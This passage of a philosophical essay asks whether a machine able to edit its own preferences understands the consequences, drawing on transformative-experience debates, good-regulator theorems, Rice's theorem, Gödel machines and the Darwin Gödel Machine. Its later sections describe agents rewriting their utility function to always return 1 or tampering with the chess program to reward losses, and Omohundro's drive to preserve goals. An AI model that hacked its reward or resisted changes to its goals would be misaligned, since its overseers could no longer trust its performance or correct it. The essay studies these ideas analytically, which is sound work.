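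Paul could answer that people agree about sharks but disagree about children. Dougherty and colleagues accept that it is hard to choose when witnesses disagree, but they don't think the novelty of the experience causes the difficulty. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though seeing toothpaste is not a new experience.

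Pettigrew (2018) shows in *Choosing for Changing Selves* how to include disagreement in the calculation. A person who doesn't know how much they would value being a parent can treat this like any other uncertain fact about the world. In his simplified example, 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent value it at 3, and 30 percent value it at −12. Someone with no reason to think they are unusual can use these percentages as their own probabilities. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If remaining childless has a utility of 0, it is the slightly better option.

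The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that figures like these may not amount to knowledge, because the person may belong to a group with very different figures. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, half of those who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her chance is 50 percent. Pettigrew points out that doctors face the same difficulty. Even if a treatment cured 98 percent of patients in a trial, a doctor may not know whether her patient belongs to a group that does worse. If Moss is right, her objection applies to many serious decisions, including ones that involve no new experience.

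Paul also objects that people who rely on statistics to choose are alienated from their own decisions, because they haven't used their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he would consult the figures only because they are evidence about what he himself would value. Friedman likewise doubts that acting on a deep desire for a child is inauthentic, however the desire arose. Even if Paul is right about authenticity, that would be a reason not to decide on such evidence, but the evidence could still provide knowledge.

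These replies seem strong enough to defeat premise 3 as a general claim, but testimony and statistics are available only when somebody else has already been through the change. People thinking of having a child can draw on the experience of millions of parents, whereas a machine considering an edit that no mind has ever made would have nobody to ask. It could compare the edit with changes it had made before, but the less the edit resembled them, the less the machine would learn.

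### Weighing present and later selves

Even someone who knew exactly which preferences they would acquire might not know which preferences to use in the calculation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of different selves with different values. He recommends choosing for the collective by taking a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves.

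One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. At present she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and that if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more.

Pettigrew gives no figures for the two jobs, so suppose that Aneri now values conservation at 8 and police work at 4, and that as a police officer she would come to value police work at 9. For simplicity, this example leaves out her past selves. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change, so the weighted average of her present and later values for it is 8 whatever the weights. If she gives her later self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w, police work scores 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w. That is more than 8 only if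 w is greater than 0.8, so she should join the police only if she gives her later self more than four times the weight of her present self.

The averages are meaningful only if the two selves measure value on the same scale. Suppose Aneri's later self multiplied all its numbers by ten. It would make the same choices, because the order and proportions of its preferences would be unchanged. But it would now value police work at 90, and a weight of only 5 percent would be enough to make Aneri join the police. A machine able to edit its own utility function could increase its numbers at any time, so it would need an independent way to compare its present values with its later ones. Pettigrew tries to provide one by matching the scales of different selves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether any such comparison succeeds is an open question. Paul also objects that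 Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

Pettigrew's method also needs information that it can't provide. Aneri has to know, at least roughly, how each job would change her values before she can assign numbers to them. Suber's machine could not have used the method to avoid becoming violent unless it already knew that violence was a likely result.

### What Paul's argument leaves open

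Of the six things an agent might want to know, Paul's argument applies most directly to what having the new preference will feel like. It also applies to how good the result will be, to the extent that this depends on the feeling. But the replies to Paul show that an agent can often estimate the value of a feeling it has never had.

The argument doesn't rule out that an agent can know which preference will result, what else in its mind will change, how it will act and what it will change next. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish not knowing what an experience is like from not knowing which experience one will have. When Paul says that a new vampire may crave human blood, she is pointing to the second kind of ignorance, which ordinary evidence can reduce. A human who had watched a thousand people become vampires could know how many of them came to crave human blood without any idea what the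 craving was like.

Paul could reply that the feeling may cause the new preferences. She discusses Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional scientist, who knows all about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Paul says that since Mary doesn't know how seeing red will feel, she doesn't know what desires the feeling will produce. That may be true if Mary has to rely on her imagination, but she would have good evidence about her own future desires if a hundred other people had left similar rooms and ninety of them had immediately wanted to paint.

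Some changes of preference don't involve any new feeling. A drinker who wants to be free of a craving usually remembers what life was like before it began. If a machine has no experiences, its new preference won't feel like anything, so there is no feeling for it to know about.

Suber mentions that a machine could try out an edit on a back-up copy of itself. The machine that hoped to become less narcissistic could watch its copy, see what it wanted and did, and see which further edits it chose. If the copy became violent, the original would have an excellent reason not to make the same edit, whether or not it knew how the violence felt. To find out about the feeling, it would have to ask the copy, whose answer would be like the testimony of Paul's vampire friends. (Suber adds that destroying the copy afterwards might be murder.)

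He also suggests that a machine could set a time limit on a change, after which it would automatically revert. It could then learn what the new preference was like by having it, which Paul thinks is the only way to learn this. But the trial might be misleading, since a week as a vampire may be very different from an eternity as one. The machine might also like its new preference so much that it deleted the time limit.

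## The case that precise control requires understanding

A machine that tries an edit on a copy of itself may learn what the edit does without learning why. The LessWrong commenter could reply that such a machine has only crude control over its preferences, and that precise control requires understanding. This reply is more plausible than the commenter's boldest claim, that being able to change one's preferences is the same thing as understanding the consequences.

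The ability and the understanding are not the same thing, because someone can have the understanding without the ability. The neurologist without an instrument does, and so do astronomers, who understand the stars but can't change them. The commenter can give up the claim that understanding always brings the ability, because answering Suber requires only that anyone with the ability also has the understanding.

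The best argument for that half combines the boldest claim with the commenter's point that preferences are extremely complicated:

1. An agent with precise control over its preferences can give itself any of a wide range of preferences, as it chooses and in many different circumstances.
2. An agent can do this only if it knows how its actions would affect its preferences.
3. Anyone who knows how their actions would affect a thing understands that thing.
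4. Preferences are so complicated that an agent with this much understanding has little left to learn about the consequences of changing them.
5. Therefore an agent with precise control over its preferences understands the consequences of changing them.

The first premise is a definition, and it requires much more than the power to end one craving. A drinker can have that power just by owning a labelled pill. The other three premises need support.

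### Making and knowing

Giambattista Vico is the best-known defender of the old idea that people understand what they can produce. In a 1710 treatise, he wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable. Daboin explains Vico's reasoning in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*. For Vico, God's knowledge is complete because God made everything and contains the elements of everything. People see most of nature only from outside, but they can know how the things they make come about. Vico therefore valued experiments, because an experimenter makes something that resembles what happens in nature.

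Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* traces the idea from ancient Greece to the J. Craig Venter Institute, which built the first synthetic bacterial cell. The scientists wrote into its DNA a sentence taken from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." Taken literally, this implies that anyone who understands stars could build one, so it is the half of the claim that the astronomers refute. The commenter's argument needs the converse, that people understand whatever they can build.

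Vico's principle covers the converse too, but bread seems to be a counterexample. Bakers made dough rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Vico could answer that the bakers made the loaf but only started the fermentation. By that standard, a machine that edits its preferences is in the baker's position. It makes the edit, but the rest of its mind, which it mostly did not make, turns the edit into a new preference. Vico's principle would help the commenter only if the machine had built its whole mind from parts it had also made.

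### Regulators and models

Some theorists have tried to prove something like the second premise mathematically. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which keep outcomes steady while conditions vary. Their examples include an airport control tower and the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations.

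In their set-up, the state of the system, s, and the regulator's action, r, together determine an outcome, z. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. (A regulator that kept a room freezing every day would therefore be optimal, because entropy measures only variation.)

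Suppose the weather is always cold, and a regulator sometimes turns on the heater and sometimes does nothing. The room is comfortable on 70 percent of days and chilly on 30 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the regulator uses the heater more often, making the split 80 to 20, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, and if it always uses the heater, the entropy is zero. A regulator that lets the same state lead to different outcomes can always lower the entropy by favouring one of them, so an optimal regulator produces only one outcome from each state.

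An optimal regulator might switch between two actions in the same state if both lead to the same outcome, but this would add complexity for no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed action for each state, such as heating when it is cold and cooling when it is hot. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

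Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator could copy the system's state as its action and still count as a model. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also count. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these needlessly complex.

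Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different notion of a model in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But some of these beliefs are too trivial to count as understanding. For example, an observer could attribute beliefs about a door to the doorstop holding it open, but those beliefs would never change.

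Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in stages, so that it has to remember some of what it learned earlier, but it must store no more than it needs. The later information must determine which of many different tasks it has to perform. Wentworth proves that such a regulator stores the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the earlier evidence.

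The last condition supports the commenter's emphasis on precision. Suppose a machine studies its own mind on Monday and learns on Tuesday which preference it needs to have. If the only possible request is to end a craving, it only has to remember which edit does that, but if the request could be for any preference, it has to remember everything that might be relevant to any of them.

### Agents with many goals

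Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their agent's world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Some goals offer a choice between several such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance must be at least 90 percent of the best possible.

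Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can see what this agent would do for each goal can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model of its world in its policy, the rule that determines its actions.

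The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose an engineer edits other machines, and a certain edit makes a machine generous with probability 0.7. She will make the edit ten times, but first she must choose whether her goal is for at most r edits to succeed or for more than r to succeed. When r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65 percent, so a good engineer chooses "more than six". When r is 7, the chance of more than seven is only about 38 percent, so she chooses "at most seven". Her switch between 6 and 7 shows that she treats the probability as roughly 0.7, even if she has never put a number on it.

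Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

The theorem does not apply if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Its choices then reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. A drinker who wants to end a craving by tonight only has to know which of two pills is more likely to work, whether their chances are 90 and 80 percent or 9 and 8 percent. Likewise, an agent that edits its preferences once, for the immediate effect, may only need to know which edit is more likely to work.

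Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that acting at random can't entirely replace an agent's knowledge of its world, provided the agent does more than half as well as the best possible agent on every goal. The choices of a randomising agent still contain a model of the world, but the estimates are less exact. To show how randomness might substitute for knowledge, Cifuentes compares two ways of testing whether a number is prime. One uses random choices and fairly well-known arithmetic, while the other avoids randomness but depends on deeper mathematics.

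### Whose knowledge is it?

These results support the second premise, but they don't show that the agent itself has the knowledge. Like the drinker with the labelled pill, a machine could rely on an expert to tell it which edit to make for each preference it wanted. If the expert is good enough, the theorem applies to the machine and the expert together, but the expert may have all the knowledge.

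Somebody would still have to understand the machine's mind, so there is reason to doubt that precise control will appear in a world where nobody understands minds. But this gives us no reason to think that everyone who has the control will also have that understanding.

Even without an expert, the agent may be unable to use what it knows. Many people can ride a bicycle but give the wrong answer when asked how they steer it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A machine might repeatedly choose the right edits but be unable to say what one of them would do.

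Such a machine could perhaps learn from its own choices. It could offer itself the engineer's bets and infer the probability it was acting on from the point where its choice changed. But it would need a reason to trust its choices, such as a good record with similar edits, and it would have to think of the relevant bet. The narcissistic machine in Suber's essay, for example, might never have thought to bet on whether it would become violent.

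### Three video games and a microchip

The third premise was that knowing how one's actions would affect a thing amounts to understanding it. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) supports something close to this. He holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by some other route, would change the second. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't bring rain, so the needle's position doesn't cause rain, even though it helps people predict rain. For Woodward, explaining an event means being able to say how it would have been different if its causes had been different.

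On Woodward's account, an agent that knows which edit would end its craving has some causal understanding, because it can answer one question about what would happen if something were changed. But such understanding comes in degrees. An electrician can answer far more of these questions about a lamp than someone who knows only which switch turns it on.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows how little a person may understand even with many such answers. Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and other early computers, as if it were an animal's brain. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, see the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at every moment, and change anything they liked. For behaviour, they watched the chip start up the video games *Donkey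 Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

In one experiment, the researchers removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors carried out simple operations, such as addition, which one game happened to need in a way the others didn't. A careless researcher might have concluded from the same results that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

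Jonas and Kording also tried other standard neuroscience methods. They found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though none directly determined that brightness. They concluded that the methods had revealed some real structure but nothing like what an electrical engineering student knows, such as how the chip fetches an instruction, adds two numbers and stores the result.

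This is good evidence for Suber's claim that a precise tool can exist without the knowledge of how to use it. Jonas and Kording had perfect precision in his sense, on a system far simpler than a brain. Anyone with their list could stop *Donkey Kong* from starting while leaving the other two games alone, which is a small case of getting a chosen result with almost no understanding.

The commenter could object that breaking a game is not precise control. To make the chip do something new of their choosing, Jonas and Kording would have needed to know much more than which single transistors mattered. There are about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and removing two together may have effects that neither removal has alone. They also did not expect their findings to hold for other games. They tested particular methods, not everything a determined investigator could do, and they warn against generalising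 from chips to brains. But the experiment shows that a person can know the results of thousands of exact changes and still not understand the system.

Trial and error can produce more constructive control without much more understanding. For centuries farmers bred sheepdogs that want to herd. They knew which parents tended to have keen puppies and used this to shape what later dogs would want, but they knew nothing about genes and very little about brains. By Woodward's standard they understood something, but they were far from understanding dogs. A machine that searched through possible edits and kept the ones that worked, as in the example of the ten switches, could end up in the same position.

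### How much is left to learn?

According to the fourth premise, an agent that can control its preferences precisely has little left to learn about the consequences. The obvious difficulty is side effects. For example, breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces got them, but also gave the dogs breathing problems.

The commenter might answer that control with side effects isn't precise. Suppose a mind has 20 features, each either on or off, and one of them is a craving. The craving is off in 524,288 of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements, and an agent that only wants to be rid of it can accept any of these. If the agent also wants its other 19 features to stay as they are, only one arrangement will do. To reach that arrangement reliably, whichever features it wanted to change, an agent would have to know a great deal about how its edits affected its whole mind.

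On this reading, the fourth premise is close to true, but very few agents will ever have precise control. Even an agent with such control might not know how it would behave when someone refused to give it what it now wanted.

The formal results also don't rule out side effects. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't require an agent to know much about rare outcomes. Suppose an edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a machine violent. For an agent with δ at 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the permitted error is almost 0.005, nearly five times that probability. The agent could act as if the danger didn't exist and still meet the theorem's standard of competence.

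Effects that the agent can't see are a further problem. Cifuentes considers agents with only partial information about the state of their world. Agents whose goals concern the hidden state must still know the relevant probabilities, though they may achieve a goal without realising it. But if their goals concern only what they can observe, they can do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world. The agent with the ten switches, which watched only its craving, is in this position.

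### Controlling one's own preferences

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies quite well to an engineer who edits another machine, because that machine is part of her environment. It is less clear that the theorem applies to a machine that edits itself.

In the theorem, the agent receives a goal from outside and keeps it until the end. Suppose instead that a machine plans to become generous in five edits, but the second happens to remove its interest in generosity. It will probably never make the third. This failure need not come from ignorance, since the machine may know what the remaining edits would do and no longer care.

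The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a machine that ruins its ability to edit itself can't go back. The same edit won't always have the same chance of working, because earlier edits may have changed the mind it acts on. Treating every possible version of the machine as a separate state would address this, but the machine would then have an enormous number of states to learn about.

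Virgo and colleagues allow for systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. But the beliefs an observer can attribute to such a system are about its environment. If a machine kept its own preferences within certain limits, their theorem would let an observer interpret it as having beliefs about the world outside it. This would not show that the machine understood its own mind. The observer also decides which states count as good, and that standard stays fixed when the system changes. But a machine that edits its preferences may change its own standard of success.

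The formal results are easier to apply if one part of the mind stays fixed while it works on another. A drinker who wants to lose a craving has a second-order desire, which can guide repeated attempts for as long as it lasts. The craving is then rather like the other machine that the engineer edits. But this works only while the edits leave the second-order desire unchanged, and when desires are closely connected, the agent may not know which edits will do so.

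### What targeted ability entails

Targeted ability over a preference requires knowing which act would change it in the chosen way, so an agent can't gain the ability before it has that knowledge. The commenter is right to that extent.

A greater ability to change one's preferences requires more knowledge. Suppose a machine can give itself many different preferences, through long plans and in changing circumstances, and its aim survives the edits. Its choices then probably have to reflect fairly accurate probabilities for what each edit will do. Some of this knowledge may belong to an adviser, and the machine may not be able to put it into words.

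An agent can have targeted ability without knowing why an edit works or what else the edit will do. Suber's machine would have had to foresee its violence only if it had been able to become less narcissistic without becoming dangerous. That ability is much harder to acquire than the ability to delete a line.

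## What a program can know about its own rewrites

A machine that can read and edit all of its own code has better access to itself than any person. Suber's machine has this access and still became violent by mistake, so access alone does not reveal what a change would do. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that logic limits what such a machine can find out.

### Programs that predict programs

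Some programs print an answer and stop, while others loop forever. Telling the two apart is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do it in every case (*Computability and Complexity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Loyola Marymount University's *Computability Theory* gives a proof in a few lines of code. Suppose somebody had written a checker, "halts", that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program would stop. A programmer could then use it to write another program, "fox", which works like this:

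1. It receives the text of some program f.
2. It uses "halts" to find out whether f would stop if f received its own text as input.
3. If the answer is yes, "fox" goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, "fox" stops.

When "fox" runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker reports that it will stop, and stops if the checker reports that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong either way, so nobody can write a checker that is always right.

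Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to program behaviour in general in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Suppose a machine had a checker that could read any mind's code and report whether that mind would ever hit anyone. For any program p, we could write a mind for a robot that first runs p, without letting p move the robot, and then hits the nearest person. The robot will hit someone if and only if p finishes. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker is right about every mind.

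Much the same proof works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not for properties of a program's text. A machine can quickly check whether its code contains a certain line, or what number it stores as the value of a knight. Suber's "perfect precision" applies to text, but what matters to the machine is mostly behaviour.

### What the theorems don't rule out

Rice's theorem shows that no single method works for every program, but we can still understand particular programs. For example, software tools have proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

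A machine considering an edit needs to know only about that edit, not about every possible program, and it can choose edits that are easy to check. It could write them in a restricted programming language in which every program finishes. It could also use a checker that approves an edit only if it can prove the edit harmless. Such a checker never approves a dangerous edit, but it also rejects some harmless ones.

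Real machines also have finite memories, so the halting problem can be solved for them in principle. One can run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it must repeat itself forever. This is little help in practice, because a memory of a million on/off switches has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

A machine that tests an edit on a back-up copy may learn more if the copy fails than if it behaves well. If the copy hits somebody on the third day, the edit is dangerous, whereas a year of good behaviour is good evidence that the edit is safe but doesn't rule out the copy hitting somebody later.

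The theorems therefore count against the claim that a being able to make any edit must know what every edit would do. They leave open the weaker claim that such a being would know the effects of the edits it actually makes. This would be true of a machine that made only edits it already understood.

### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine with roughly this policy. It may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent and reasonably rich set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable.

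The machine's initial program has one part that deals with the outside world, perhaps by steering a robot, and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms describing the hardware, the program's own code, the environment, and a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number. It continues until it finds a possible rewrite and a proof of this statement:

utility of making the rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

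Only then does the machine carry out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

If the program leaves its code unchanged, it will keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that making a given rewrite now is better than leaving the code unchanged therefore shows that it is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find. The comparison also includes any further rewrites that this one would lead to. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent.

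A Gödel machine always has some knowledge of the consequences before it changes its code, as the LessWrong commenter expected, but this is because Schmidhuber built in that requirement. A machine built without it would have the same access to its code and could change it without knowing anything about the consequences.

The machine may also know little about a rewrite it has proved useful. It needs to show only that one option is better than another, not how good either is. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine might easily prove that the rewrite is worth the small amount of time it takes, without knowing what it will later do with the faster searcher.

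This requirement means that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber accepts that in some specially constructed environments it would never prove any rewrite useful. To the worry that Rice's theorem might leave only trivial improvements provable, he replies that the theorem is about infinite ranges of cases, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. That is a fair answer to the objection, but a proof can exist and still be far too hard to find.

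A Gödel machine may replace its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. MacIntosh's man with the marbles could pass this test, since he gets more of what he wants by giving up his present preference. Schmidhuber also describes dull environments in which repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. There the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and so never prove anything again. It would still have correctly predicted that the deletion served its utility function.

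Schmidhuber notes a small exception to the machine's ability to read itself. Its record of which instruction it is carrying out changes while the machine is reading that record, though the machine can often work out the value by reasoning instead.

### Testing instead of proving

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Schmidhuber's machine had no feasible version until powerful language-model agents arrived. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* but gave up on proof, because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system would be beneficial. For example, they point out that a tool for running tests sounds useful to any programmer, but one designed for a different set-up may only confuse the agent.

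Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with a single coding agent, which is a Python program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
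4. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. On SWE-bench, where an agent must change existing Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent in about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

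The agents could edit their own code with perfect precision in Suber's sense, but they often couldn't tell which edits would help. Some rewrites lowered an agent's score, and others destroyed its ability to edit code. Even two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, did worse than their parents.

The archive made this trial and error much safer than the brain surgery Suber compared it to, because a disastrous rewrite spoiled only one copy and the system could go back to an earlier agent. A machine that keeps copies of itself can therefore safely try a change while knowing much less about its consequences than a patient would need to know. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each rewrite built on the latest working version, a poor rewrite made later improvements harder.

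Test results can be misleading, however. The system's best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent of the full set. The agent with the highest score on a small test is often partly lucky. Tests also miss changes in anything they don't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make the agents less safe from one generation to the next, and that the agents' code might become too complicated for people to follow.

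The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its code but not its goals. Zhang and colleagues kept the language model frozen, although retraining it might have changed its preferences. The agents also couldn't alter the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents, so success always meant solving more programming tasks. The experiment supports Suber's broader warning about deep structure, but it is only indirect evidence about preferences. A machine that edits its preferences may also change the standard by which it judges the result, and it has no external benchmark against which to correct the mistake.

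Later systems can rewrite more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to make edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Information about descendants would be useful to a machine at risk of "desire surfing", since an edit that looks harmless may lead to others that aren't.

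### Why an agent might keep its goals

An agent that could rewrite its goals might not want to. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. For example, a machine that wants to win at chess is more likely to win next year if it still wants to win then, so deleting that goal would be a mistake by its current standard.

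The argument works only if the machine knows what the edit does. If it thought the edit would only speed up its play, it would have no reason to refuse.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved a version of Omohundro's conclusion. Hibbard's agent repeatedly chooses an action and the policy it will follow next. It adopts a new policy only if that policy is strictly better than its current one. Hibbard also assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Under these conditions, the agent never changes its policy, and so never changes its utility function.

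Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that this result would also hold for an agent that doesn't foresee what its modifications do. Such an agent sees no advantage in changing itself, so its goals are safe only because it breaks ties in favor of staying as it is.

### Three agents with the same power

Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on breaking ties in this way. In their model, at each step the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. It can install any of the available utility functions at any step.

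The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor, γ, determines how much less later steps count. If γ is 0.9, the next step counts for 90 percent as much as this one, the step after that for 81 percent, and so on. The most the agent can get in total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that have the same power to change themselves but evaluate their choices differently. Let u be the agent's present utility function and u′ the one that a choice would install. Let h be the history after the agent has acted and seen the result. Let π be the policy the agent is now planning with, and π′ the policy it would actually follow after the change. E is expected value, and V is the value of everything that comes later.

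- A hedonistic agent maximises E[u′(h) + γV(h, π)]. It judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent maximises E[u(h) + γV(h, π)]. It judges the future by its present utility function, but overlooks how the change would affect its later actions.
- A realistic agent maximises E[u(h) + γV(h, π′)]. It judges the future by its present utility function and takes into account how it would act after the change.

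(Each agent works out V by applying its own rule again at every later step.)

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which its utility function counts. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and make its utility function return 1 whatever happens.

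To put numbers on this, suppose that the agent earns an average utility of 0.6 per step when it plays properly. After the rewrite every position would seem perfect to it, so it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by its original utility function. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that, as in the formal model, it can make a normal move at the same time as the rewrite. The three agents would then value their options like this:

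| Agent | Keeping its utility function | Setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, so it makes the rewrite. The ignorant agent expects to play equally well however it modifies itself, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

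Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the utility function that returns 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no choice could score higher. They also prove that, for an ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value, so it might install something terrible by accident at any time.

Under the theorem about realistic agents, if the agent starts with the best policy by its own formula, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by the original utility function. The main idea of the proof is that if a new policy would choose a worse action after something the agent might observe, installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the present one, so the agent wouldn't install it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as one that lets it reach the same decisions faster.

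The theorem applies only to changes to the utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it sends high rewards for lost games.

### What the three agents know

In the model, the ignorant agent has as much power to change itself as the realistic one. An agent can therefore have unlimited ability to change its utility function and still fail to foresee how it will then behave. This is another reason to reject the commenter's boldest claim, that being able to change one's preferences is the same thing as understanding the consequences.

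The ignorant agent even has targeted ability, since it can choose a particular utility function and reliably get it. This is easy in the model because each choice is labelled with the utility function it installs. The agent therefore knows which preference a change will produce, but not how it will act afterwards.

More knowledge would not help the hedonistic agent keep its original goal. Its formula also leaves out how the rewrite will affect its actions, but Everitt and colleagues say that an equivalent theorem holds for a version that includes this effect. That version could foresee every game it would lose and still make the rewrite, because it judges those games by the utility function it will have when it loses them.

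An agent can also have knowledge that it doesn't use. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent's model of the world could include the effects of self-modification even though the agent chooses by the ignorant formula. Determining whether a machine "knows" what a rewrite will do therefore requires looking at how it makes decisions as well as at what it has stored.

In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly, by name, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that the names could be the texts of computer programs. Some policies must be unnamed, so even this agent can't adopt every possible policy. To evaluate its options, a realistic agent has to know how each program would behave. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine this for every program.

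Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its modifications do. They don't argue that it gains this knowledge from being able to modify itself, and they say that future work should replace the assumption with an ability to learn. They conclude that Omohundro's drive to preserve goals is effective only if an agent can anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its present utility function. The commenter can't use the theorem to show that a machine able to rewrite itself will know what it is doing, because the theorem assumes that it will.

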